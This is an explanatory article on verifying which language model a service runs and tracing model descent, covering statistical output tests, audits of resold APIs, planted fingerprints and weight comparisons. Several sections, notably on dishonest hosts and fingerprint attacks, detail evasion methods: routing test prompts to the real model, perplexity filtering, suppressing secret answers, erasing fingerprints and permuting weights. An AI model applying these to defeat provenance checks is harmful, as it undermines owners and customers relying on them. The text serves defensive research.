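The investigator sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of M, with the same settings, and collects several answers to each. Let $k(a,b)$ be the number of positions at which answers $a$ and $b$ have the same token. If $r$ and $r'$ are reference answers to a prompt and $s$ and $s'$ are the service's answers, the test statistic is

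$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k(r,r')} + \overline{k(s,s')} - 2\,\overline{k(r,s)}$$

where the bars mean averages. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose that two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two of the service's answers, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, whereas identical models would give about 0. To get a p-value, the investigator shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the statistic is at least as large.

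Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages, collecting an average of ten answers per passage. At a 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of the same model. It detected every swap between different models, except some within the Llama family, where power was about 75%. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. This sensitivity helps customers check whether a service has changed the model, but it makes the test unsuitable for tracing descent, since a model derived from the original should fail the test.

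*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of test much cheaper by asking models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, even when told to choose at random. Suppose M picked blue in 600 of 1,000 stored answers, but the service picks it in 20 of 50. A chi-squared test, which compares these counts with those expected if both picked blue at the same rate, gives a p-value of about 0.005. The full method combines the p-values from five questions so that strong evidence from one question can decide the result.

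Miao and colleagues tested the method on 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models they examined in most detail, 250 requests gave the right decision more than 99.5% of the time on average, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents. However, 15 of every 16 cases in that average were substitutions, so wrongly flagging 5% of honest services, the rate the method aims for, would lower it by only 0.3 percentage points. At that rate, a customer who tested an honest service every week would expect two or three false alarms a year.

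### What audits have found

Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11 as different from Meta's released weights. Some were further from those weights than a different model would have been. This doesn't prove that the hosts swapped the model. Perplexity's answers, for example, varied less than the original model's, which a different sampling setting could also cause.

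*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without saying where the answers come from. It found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three services. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the model identified by the fingerprinting tool LLMmap didn't match the one advertised. On endpoints whose models were known, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one mismatch on average.

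Some of the 11 failures are stronger evidence of fraud than others. One service's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and two services' DeepSeek-Reasoner looked like DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. A service could plausibly make these substitutions to save money. But one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

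LLMmap matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a much weaker model. Yet the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, which GLM-4-9B could hardly have done. The matches were also poor, with distances of 21 and 23.5 compared with 13 for the official service. The hosts may have used a model missing from LLMmap's list, or sent only some questions to a weaker one. Model Equality Testing also found that these endpoints' answers differed from the official ones. There is therefore much stronger evidence that something had changed than there is for any particular replacement.

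A service can also pass an identity test and still give customers less than they paid for. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model but limited how much it could reason before answering.

### How a dishonest host can pass

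A system prompt or an unusual temperature can make an honest service fail an identification test. Miao and colleagues found that even small changes to such settings led their test to reject some unchanged models. A dishonest host can therefore blame a failed test on its settings. LLMmap should be less affected, because its developers trained it on many configurations.

A host can also filter the answers. Pasquini and colleagues simulated a host that replaced any answer containing a model name or typical refusal phrase with another model's answer. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but they restored most of it by asking other kinds of question. Thirty ordinary requests, such as asking for a film recommendation, were also enough to identify the model about 90% of the time, and a host can't block requests like these without making the service useless.

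A host is harder to catch when it uses a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a host that answered some requests with an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When the host did this for 20% of requests, Model Equality Testing flagged it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest host. The MMD is a squared distance, so replacing 20% of the answers produces only $0.2^2$, or 4%, of the signal from replacing them all.

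An investigator can overcome random mixing by sending more queries and, if they know the substitute model, can also estimate what share of requests it answers. For example, if M answers "blue" 60% of the time, the substitute 20% and the service 50%, the substitute is answering about a quarter of the requests. Miao and colleagues extend this calculation to several questions and candidate models.

But more queries don't help if the host recognises the test and sends those requests to the real M. A fixed set of unusual questions is easy to recognise, so prompts that look like the customer's normal traffic and change often are safer. Model Equality Testing allows this because it works with any prompts for which the investigator can get reference answers.

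Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to customers reliably catches a host determined to hide which model it is running. They suggest running the model inside secure hardware that can certify which weights are loaded. In their trial, this reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, but the host has to agree to use the hardware.

### Testing for descent by comparing answers

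Fine-tuning can change the answers that LLMmap relies on. Among five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Pasquini and colleagues examined, the one trained on medical data differed most from the original. Its answers named OpenAI as its developer, and its refusals used different wording. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could identify the parents of 22 derived models. LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for only 5 of them and in the top three for 11, with an AUROC of about 0.70.

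*Model Provenance Testing*, by Ivica Nikolić and colleagues, measures a more general similarity. The investigator gives many prompts to the suspect, the suspected parent and several unrelated control models, and records the next token each produces. All competent models will complete "The capital of France is" the same way, so raw agreement is weak evidence of a link. The investigator therefore tests whether the suspect agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any control.

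Suppose that the suspect matches the parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the best control on 500. If the two counts are treated as independent, the pooled match rate is 0.56, and

$$z = \frac{0.62 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)}} \approx 5.4$$

A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 30 million tests if the counts were independent, but they come from the same prompts. If the suspect matched both models on 400 prompts, it matched only the parent on 220 and only the control on 100. A paired test uses only the 320 prompts where the suspect matched one model and not the other. It gives $z = 120/\sqrt{320} \approx 6.7$, so treating the counts as independent understates the evidence in this case.

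A high $z$ shows only that the suspect resembles the parent more than the control does. Similar training data could also explain this, so the controls should include models trained on similar data, with a similar size and purpose. Agreement is also symmetric, so the investigator needs other evidence, such as release dates, to tell parent from child.

A hostile host can reduce the agreement by adding a system prompt, raising the temperature, fine-tuning the model further or mixing in an unrelated model. If the unrelated model answers half the requests and matches both the parent and the control on half the prompts, the expected count falls from 620 to 560 and $z$ falls to 2.7. Four times as many prompts would bring $z$ back to 5.4. If the host recognises the test prompts and answers all of them with the unrelated model, the advantage disappears.

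### Testing for the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the need for control models by using the order of M's training examples. Their method, palimpsestic membership inference, is named after manuscripts in which traces of older writing survive under the new. Because models memorize late training examples best, a descendant of M should tend to give higher probabilities to passages from late in M's training.

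Some passages are easier to predict than others, but if the developer shuffled the data, a passage's difficulty did not affect its position in training. If the suspect is unrelated, the rank correlation between training position and the suspect's probabilities for $n$ passages therefore has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. With many passages, even a weak correlation is strong evidence that the suspect is related. With 10,001 passages, the standard deviation is 0.01, so a correlation of 0.06 is six standard deviations from zero and has a p-value of about 1 in a billion.

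This reasoning fails if the developer didn't shuffle the data, or if someone trained a separate model on the same data in the same order. Outsiders also can't run the test unless the developer shares the training order.

Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves the evidence intact. Most of the fine-tuned models in the original experiments still had very small p-values. Withholding probabilities is a much easier defence for a host. The test works best when the investigator can get the suspect model's probabilities for chosen training passages, which chat services seldom provide. Without them, the investigator has to use the text-only version of the test, which needs several hundred thousand tokens of output. A host can slow the collection of this text by limiting requests, and can weaken the signal by mixing in another model's answers.

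### Signatures in token probabilities

Token probabilities can also identify a model through the design of its final layer. In 2024, Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta showed that this layer leaves a signature in a model's outputs. The layer turns a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$, into one logit for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, by multiplying $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$:

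$$z = Wh$$

Typically $d$ is a few thousand, while $V$ can be over 100,000. The logits therefore can't vary freely, and the probabilities of different tokens are related in fixed ways that depend on $W$.

A tiny model with four tokens and two internal numbers might always produce probabilities that satisfy $p_1p_2 = p_3p_4$. For example, it might give 42%, 12%, 18% and 28% for one prompt, and 40%, 10%, 40% and 10% for another. A model with a different final layer would follow a different rule, so a few sets of probabilities would be enough to tell the two apart. A real model has many thousands of such rules.

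A system prompt changes $h$ but not $W$, so the rules still hold. They also hold when the temperature changes, because that divides all the logits by the same number. Fine-tuning breaks them if it changes the final layer, but a copy fine-tuned only in other layers keeps the signature. The signature is therefore good evidence for the service claim and sometimes for descent. A host can still defeat the test by sending the investigator's requests to the real M.

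Hiding the probabilities is simpler. Services used to let customers raise the logits of chosen tokens, which let them recover the full set of probabilities a few tokens at a time. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted this feature after researchers showed how to exploit it. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers they surveyed returned no probabilities, and none returned more than the top 20. Without the full set, an investigator can't check most of the rules.

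If M is an open-weight model, the investigator can recover some of this evidence by running a copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes one such method, the Rank-based Uniformity Test. For each prompt, the investigator takes one answer from the service and about 100 from the local copy, scores them all using the copy's probabilities, and records where the service's answer ranks. If the service is running the same model, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of high or low ranks suggests a different model or different settings. For a closed model such as Claude, only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can run this test.

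## Planting secret queries before release

A developer who expects copying can train a model before release to give odd answers to secret questions, called planted fingerprints. The developer can later put these questions to any service it suspects, and needs only the ordinary replies. An unrelated model would almost never give the expected answers, so a few matches can be strong evidence that the service runs the model or a descendant of it. But whoever hosts the copy can filter the questions that reach the model and the answers it returns.

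### Training in a secret answer

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) used ten secret questions. Each contained a jumble of characters drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The answer to all ten was the Japanese word for hedgehog. For each secret question and its answer, the developer adds about five ordinary instructions to keep the model behaving normally, so the training set had at most 60 examples. Planting the fingerprint in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took less than a minute on one processor.

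This fingerprint can easily fail if the host adds a system prompt. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) found that a system prompt telling the model to be courteous cut the probability of the secret answer to below 4%. For their own scheme, they train the model on each secret question under many different system prompts, and with random tokens before and after the question.

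Chain & Hash also limits the owner's choice of answers. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A cryptographic hash function then determines which answer goes with each question. The function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. Its input includes both complete lists, so changing one question changes all the answers. This makes it hard for someone to claim another company's model by looking for questions that the model already answers in a way that supports the claim.

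The owner declares a match if at least two of the ten replies begin with the expected answer. Russinovich and colleagues found that models without the fingerprint gave the expected answer less than once in 1,000 times. At that rate, the chance of two or more matches is about

$$\binom{10}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^2 = 4.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

or 1 in 22,000. A fingerprinted model that gives each secret answer 90% of the time would pass more than 99.99% of the time.

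### Planting thousands of questions

An owner with only ten secret questions will soon run out if proving a claim means revealing some of them. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), also led by Nasery, introduced Perinucleus fingerprints, which an owner can plant in much larger numbers. The questions are in ordinary language, and for each one the owner picks an answer just outside the words the model is most likely to predict. If a model would normally recommend walking, swimming or cycling as exercise, the secret answer might be "fencing". Such an answer makes sense, so the model can learn it with little disruption, but other models seldom give it. The method planted 24,576 fingerprints in one model without noticeably harming its performance.

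### Surviving a merge

Developers usually merge models fine-tuned from the same base, which dilutes whatever the owner trained into any one of them. If $\theta_b$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta_o$ for the owner's, a merge that gives the owner's model a share $\alpha$ keeps only that share of the owner's changes:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta_b + \alpha(\theta_o - \theta_b)$$

If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, a 10% share brings it back to 0.51, before the other models' changes are added.

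*MERGEPRINT* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2025) builds this dilution into the training. It first searches for a question that already makes the secret answer fairly likely, which keeps the weight changes small. It then adjusts the owner's weights until the diluted model, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, gives that answer.

In merges of two 7-billion-parameter models, this fingerprint survived even when the owner's model had only a 10% share, while Instructional Fingerprinting had nearly disappeared at 50%. It was less reliable in a 3-billion-parameter model. With one merging method and a 10% share, the secret answer appeared about 60% of the time. In an equal merge of seven models, the fingerprint survived one merging method but not another.

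### Finding odd questions for an unmodified model

An owner who has already released a model can no longer plant anything in it, but can still search for questions that only this model answers in a particular way. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) asks for a random number and adds a string of meaningless-looking tokens. Software repeatedly changes the string and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to answer with a chosen number, such as 314. Other models should pick other numbers. Gubri and colleagues had to stop the software from putting parts of the answer in the string, such as "thirty-one" or "XIV". A single question identified the model more than 95% of the time, with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

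TRAP tests for an exact copy of the model, while *ProFLingo* (2024) uses the same kind of search to trace derived models. ProFLingo puts odd text in front of a common-knowledge question so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer, such as that the Sun rises in the north. The owner compares how often the suspect model and unrelated models give these answers. RoFL, a later method, searches for questions that work on both the original model and several models derived from it, which should make the questions less sensitive to fine-tuning.

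### What survives ordinary fine-tuning

The table shows how well five of these schemes survived fine-tuning by someone who wasn't trying to remove them. Most of the tests used Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions and answers.

| Scheme | What remained after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Between none and all of the fingerprints, depending on the study |
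| Chain & Hash | Enough for a match in every test, though some needed many rounds of questions |
| Perinucleus | 77% of 1,024 fingerprints; more than 60% of 8,192 |
| MergePrint | The secret answer every time |
| TRAP | Nothing |

The original study of Instructional Fingerprinting reported no losses, but Yamabe and colleagues got the secret answer only 34% of the time after fine-tuning on Alpaca. *EverTracer* (2025) reports 0% for two Llama models. The researchers planted the fingerprint with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and they suggest that this may have weakened it. An owner therefore can't rely on a published survival rate without testing the particular model and training method.

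The figures for Chain & Hash are the number of rounds of questions an owner would need for a 99% chance of two different matches. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, medical conversations or both, 35 rounds were enough in all but one of the 48 combinations of model, question type and system prompt. The exception needed 270 rounds, which a host might notice or block.

### A host who wants the check to fail

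Nasery and colleagues attacked ten schemes, assuming a host that has the full weights and can change both the model and its replies. The host knows the method but not the secret questions, and has no equally good model that could reword its replies. Because the host also needs to keep its customers, the researchers measured how much each attack lowered the model's average score on four benchmarks. They used Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters.

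They found four weaknesses, most of which affect several schemes:

- **Verbatim matching.** Many owners check whether a reply begins with the exact secret answer. A host can defeat this check by steering the model away from its first choice of opening words. With Instructional Fingerprinting, changing only the first token was enough. The owner can instead look for a keyword anywhere in the reply, but the host can respond by suppressing the suspected answer, and words like it, for longer.
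- **Overconfident answers.** A model is usually far more certain of a memorised answer than of an ordinary one. A host can therefore interfere only when the model seems suspiciously certain, which leaves most customers' replies unchanged. Training the fingerprint less strongly doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary fine-tuning then erases it more easily.
- **Unnatural queries.** Questions produced by an automatic search often look like gibberish, so a host can refuse to answer them.
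- **Leaked statistics.** If the secret answers share a pattern, the pattern may also appear in ordinary replies, where the host can study it.

To recognise unnatural questions, the host can use a small language model to calculate their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A text's perplexity is 50 if each token has a probability of 1 in 50, and 50,000 if each has a probability of 1 in 50,000. Perplexity separated RoFL's questions from real users' questions almost perfectly.

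The fourth weakness matters most for a scheme that trains a green-list watermark into the model's answers on one subject, such as health. The owner asks health questions and tests the replies for the watermark. But about 35% of texts that the model wrote from unrelated prompts also contained the watermark. The host could compare the model's word choices with another model's, learn some of the favoured words and make them less likely.

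The table gives the share of secret questions that failed under attack. The middle column covers owners who accept the secret answer anywhere in the reply or use a similarly lenient check. Of the three schemes not yet described, Implicit Fingerprints pairs natural questions with longer, related answers, while FPEdit and EditMF alter selected weights to insert a short phrase or a made-up fact.

| Scheme | Questions that failed | With looser matching | Usefulness lost |
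|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 95% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | 100% | 100% | About 5–10% |
| FPEdit | 100% | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | 94% | About 70% on a Llama model | Almost none |
| MergePrint | 100% | Query blocked | Almost none |
| ProFLingo | 100% | Query blocked | Almost none |
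| RoFL | 100% | Query blocked | Almost none |
| Subject-specific watermark | 65% | Statistical test | 8% |

MergePrint survived every kind of change in the earlier tests that left the model reasonably intact, but it failed completely here. It was designed to make the trained answer durable, but the host only had to block the strange-looking question and never had to remove the answer.

These percentages count failed questions, and an accusation can succeed even if many questions fail. For the watermark, a question failed if the test on its reply gave a p-value of 0.01 or more. An owner who asked 100 questions would still get about 35 results below 0.01, while a model without the watermark should produce about one. The evidence against the host would be very strong, provided the test's p-values are accurate and the replies are independent.

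### Combining several models

A host that has copied several good models violates Nasery and colleagues' assumption that it has no other model of equal quality. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) combined three models, each with a different fingerprint, into one service. When an owner asked a secret question, only one of the three had therefore been trained to give the expected answer.

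In one version of the attack, the models choose each token together, and the software generally drops tokens that only one model rates as likely. In the other, each model writes a complete reply, then votes for the most natural-looking reply from another model. The service returns the reply with the most votes.

Fu and colleagues tested Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and Implicit Fingerprints, with ten secret questions for each model. The token-by-token version suppressed every secret answer in the main experiment. The voting version suppressed an average of 98% for Instructional Fingerprinting, 100% for Chain & Hash and 78% for Implicit Fingerprints, and did worse when all the models used the same scheme. It was least effective against Implicit Fingerprints, whose secret answers look more like ordinary text. In one case, five of the ten answers still appeared.

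The token-by-token version also matched or beat the best single model in each group on six benchmarks. Because the host loses no quality, this attack is more realistic than running a second model just to reword replies. However, the host needs several models of similar ability and has to run three of them for every reply.

### Erasing a fingerprint by training

A host can also try to remove the secret answers from the weights. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first trains the model on questions paired with wrong answers, which disrupts the memorised pairs, and then trains it on correct examples to restore its normal abilities. The whole process needs fewer than 1,000 examples.

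When Fu and colleagues tried this method on Mistral and Qwen models, it removed 90% to 100% of the fingerprints from all three schemes, while ordinary fine-tuning removed none. But each scheme needed different training settings. A host that doesn't know the secret questions can't easily tell whether it has chosen the right settings, and might damage the model without removing the fingerprint.

The effect of merging the copy with an unfingerprinted model was even less predictable. In Fu and colleagues' tests, an equal mix removed two of the three fingerprints from Qwen, but no mix removed any from Mistral.

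The host can erase a fingerprint much more easily after seeing some of the secret questions, which the owner might reveal in a lawsuit, for instance. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested this by giving an attacker half of the secret pairs. Further training reduced the model's accuracy on those pairs to zero. Accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed at or above 70% when the owner had divided the fingerprint into four parts, and at or above 80% with eight parts. An owner can therefore reveal some questions and keep others for a later dispute, as long as the pairs are different enough that erasing some doesn't erase the rest.

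### Asking more questions

More questions also help when an attack suppresses most but not all of the secret answers. Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase every reply from a model with a Chain & Hash fingerprint. Only two of the ten secret answers survived, just enough for a match. If each answer has a 20% chance of surviving, an owner with ten questions will get at least two surviving answers 62% of the time. With 30 questions, that rises to 99%, but the false positive rate also rises, from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 2,300.

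The 95% figure for Chain & Hash in the table also leaves the owner some evidence, because about six of the 128 fingerprints that Nasery and colleagues had planted still produced their secret answers. An unrelated model that gave each answer once in 1,000 times would produce 0.13 of them on average. But the one-in-1,000 rate applies to replies that begin with the secret answer. If the owner accepts "Sure" or "Absolutely" anywhere in a reply, many unrelated models will match by chance. An owner who loosens the matching rule has to measure the false positive rate again, preferably with rarer answers.

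If each customer's copy contains a different set of questions, two customers can also compare their copies and reject any answer on which they disagree. Russinovich and colleagues suggest giving every pair of copies at least two questions in common, which requires at least $N(N-1)$ questions for $N$ copies, or 90 for ten. Perinucleus could easily supply that many, but adding questions doesn't help against an attack that suppresses every answer.

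### Accepting similar answers

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a fingerprint designed for cases where the host edits the model's replies. A trusted authority keeps a secret encoder that turns ordinary sentences into coded text. The owner trains the model to turn the coded text back into the original sentence, with extra information that lets the authority correct errors. The authority then checks whether the reply is similar enough to the original sentence.

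The fingerprint survived every test in which the attacker deleted words, replaced them with synonyms or paraphrased the reply, as well as training against a secret pair that the attacker had seen. But it made some models noticeably worse, with Mistral 7B's score on a set of language tasks falling from 64% to 55%. The coded questions also aren't natural language, so a host could probably recognise and block them as it would block RoFL's.

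### Making the questions look ordinary

Nasery and colleagues recommend secret questions that look like ordinary users' questions and answers that don't stand out in the model's probabilities. They also advise owners to avoid exact matching and to make each fingerprint independent of the others. Some newer schemes follow only part of this advice. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) mixes languages within a question to try to pass a perplexity filter, but still checks whether the reply begins with a fixed answer.

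Two other schemes rely on patterns in meaning. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), the owner trains the model to organise its answers on one subject in particular ways, then looks for the same structures in replies to new, natural questions. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads an owner's signature over the content of many natural replies. The signature survived fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging and changes to the questions. An innocent host might also make most of these changes, so these results are only weak evidence that the signature would survive deliberate evasion.

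*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Its method, LLMPrint, searches for prompts that reveal which of two words an unmodified model prefers. An attacker who knew the exact prompts and word pairs could train the model to reverse those preferences and escape detection completely. An attacker who knew only the general method had to guess which preferences to change, and the owner could still identify nearly all the altered models. This is good evidence that keeping the prompts secret protects the fingerprint from retraining, but the attackers in these tests didn't try to filter out the prompts before they reached the model.

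## Comparing weights to establish lineage

When a suspect model's weights are public, an investigator can compare them directly with the source model's. Related models usually have similar weights, even after extensive further training. But an evader can rearrange the weights without changing the model's answers, so the investigator needs a comparison that works even on rearranged weights.

### Why related models have similar weights

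Developers normally start a new model from random numbers. To compare two models, an investigator can write all the weights of each as one long list, or vector, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two weight vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random vectors of $n$ numbers, it is typically within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of zero, or 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion weights. Training two models from independent random weights doesn't make their weights more similar, because nothing ties a particular function to a particular position in the network. A unit that responds to French text might be number 40 in one model and number 3,000 in the other.

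Fine-tuning usually changes a model's trained weights only slightly. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-7B with many other models and found that its fine-tuned descendants were very similar to it, while models that other developers trained from scratch had almost zero similarity. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured a similarity of 0.9985 between Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 1.5, a version fine-tuned on 370 million tokens.

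A low score can also have a trivial cause. Zhang and colleagues got only 0.025 for WizardMath, another fine-tuned Llama 2, although a more careful comparison of its last two layers gave 0.9994. The low score may be because developers often add a token to the vocabulary when they fine-tune, which adds a row to one matrix and shifts every later number in the list. For Llemma, a mathematics model whose further training was much longer, Zhang and colleagues got 0.01, while *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.51.

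### Rearranging the weights

An evader can reduce the cosine similarity on purpose. For example, a small network might have two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive. The first-layer weights are (1, 0) for the first unit and (0, 1) for the second, and the output is 2 times the first unit's result plus 3 times the second's. For inputs of 4 and 5, the output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23.

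Now the evader swaps the two hidden units. The first-layer weights become (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the output weights become 3 and 2. The output is still 3 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 23, and the swap doesn't change the output for any other inputs either. But the first layer, written as a vector, has changed from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 0), so its cosine similarity with the original has fallen from 1 to 0.

A single layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units of this kind, and an evader can shuffle each layer separately. Attention layers, which let a model relate one token to another, allow further changes. Such a layer uses its query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. The evader can choose any invertible matrix $C$ and replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q C$ and $W_K^\top$ with $C^{-1} W_K^\top$. The two changes cancel, just as 6 × 2 and 3 × 4 give the same result. (Many recent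 models also rotate the queries and keys according to each token's position, which restricts the choice of $C$.)

### Products that stay the same

HuRef handles these changes by comparing products of matrices. Let $E$ be the model's embedding table, which gives each token in the vocabulary a row of numbers. One of HuRef's three "invariant terms" is

$$M = E\, W_Q W_K^\top E^\top$$

Suppose the evader uses a matrix $P$ to reorder the columns of the embedding table, adjusts the other matrices to match, and also applies $C$. The investigator then calculates

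$$(EP)(P^\top W_Q C)(C^{-1} W_K^\top P)(P^\top E^\top) = M$$

because $PP^\top$ and $CC^{-1}$ both cancel. The other two terms combine the embedding table with different pairs of matrices. The investigator calculates the terms for both models and takes the cosine similarity.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a change that doesn't cancel in HuRef's products. Before each attention layer, the model multiplies every number in its internal state by a learned scaling factor. The evader can rotate the internal state, choose new scaling factors and adjust the neighbouring matrices so that the output stays the same. HuRef's products leave out the scaling factors, so the change alters them. For Vicuna, the three terms fell from between 0.99 and 1.00 to between 0.09 and 0.16, while unrelated models scored between −0.01 and 0.13. An investigator could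 cancel this change by including the scaling factors in the product, but an evader might then find another that doesn't cancel.

GhostSpec, a method from Wang and colleagues, compares the singular values of two models' weViights. These values measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions, and they don't change when the axes are reordered or rotated. GhostSpec calculates them for two products of attention weight matrices in each layer and keeps only the largest, because fine-tuning mostly affects the small ones. If the models have different numbers of layers, GhostSpec finds the best match between layers while keeping them in order.

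On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec reached an F-measure of 0.987, compared with 0.961 for REEF and 0.901 for plain cosine similarity. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each method used the threshold that worked best on those same pairs. GhostSpec's matrix products also omit the scaling factors, so the change that defeats HuRef should alter their singular values too.

### Comparing internal responses

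REEF gives both models the same texts and compares their internal responses. For $m$ texts, the investigator records one layer's response to each text as a row of a table $X$, then subtracts the average of each column. The matrix $K_X = XX^\top$ shows how similarly the model represents each pair of texts. The investigator does the same for the other model to get $K_Y$, and compares the two with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

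$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_X, K_Y\rangle}{\|K_X\|\,\|K_Y\|}$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. Both matrices are $m \times m$, so the models can differ in size. If the evader rotates or shuffles the internal state with a matrix $R$, then $(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, and the score doesn't change. The change that defeats HuRef only rotates the state that passes between layers, so REEF should survive it too.

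Zhang and colleagues calculated REEF scores using 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models derived from Llama 2 7B scored 0.96 on average, while unrelated models scored 0.24. The gap was much smaller when Wang and colleagues used Mistral 7B as the source. Derived models scored between 0.85 and 0.89, but two unrelated models, Yi-1.5-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.83 and 0.75. Models trained on similar text may represent it in similar ways, so a high REEF score is weaker evidence of descent than the first result suggests.

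### Calculating a p-value by shuffling

Neither a HuRef score nor a REEF score gives the probability of a chance match. Zhu and colleagues calculate that probability with a statistical test that uses the same kind of shuffle as the evader. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from separate random weights.

A developer draws the starting weights for all the hidden units in a layer in the same way, and standard training treats the units alike. Shuffling the units before training therefore has the same effect as shuffling them afterwards, so the finished model's units were equally likely to end up in any order. If a suspect model is independent of the source model, the two should be no more similar with the suspect's units in their actual order than in a random one.

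The investigator measures the actual similarity $s_0$, shuffles the source model's units $T$ times and measures the similarities $s_1, \dots, s_T$. Under the null hypothesis, $s_0$ is equally likely to have any rank among the $T+1$ values. The chance that it is among the top $k$ is $k/(T+1)$, so the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } s_t \ge s_0}{T+1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The calculation requires no assumptions about how the developer trained the suspect model, so the owner of the original model doesn't have to trust the developer's account.

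*Instructional Fingerprinting* found that related models can have weights further apart than unrelated ones. The shuffles also help with this problem, because they provide a separate baseline for each pair of models.

A faster version doesn't need millions of shuffles. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether unit 1 tends to go with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on. If the models are independent, the units are paired in random order. As with the test based on training order, even a weak rank correlation is strong evidence of a link when there are thousands of units. The test combines the p-values from all the layers.

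Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. The test found all 69 related pairs, with p-values below $10^{-307}$, the smallest their software could record. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, which had about 750 billion tokens of additional training, more than a third of the original amount. Comparing the models' outputs was less reliable, since Code Llama's output probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

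They also tested miqu-1-70b, the leaked Mistral model, and found that it was related to Llama 2 70B. This agrees with Mensch's public statement that Mistral had retrained the leaked model from Llama 2.

### Matching the hidden units first

If the evader shuffles the hidden units, the faster test compares the wrong units and finds no link. Zhu and colleagues' more robust test first identifies where each unit was moved. It relies on a common design in which each hidden unit calculates two numbers, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies them. Each unit has a row of weights in both the gate matrix and the up matrix, so an evader who moves one row has to move the other to the same place.

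1. The investigator runs the same text through both models and pairs up their hidden units using only the gate numbers.
2. The investigator pairs them up again using only the up numbers.
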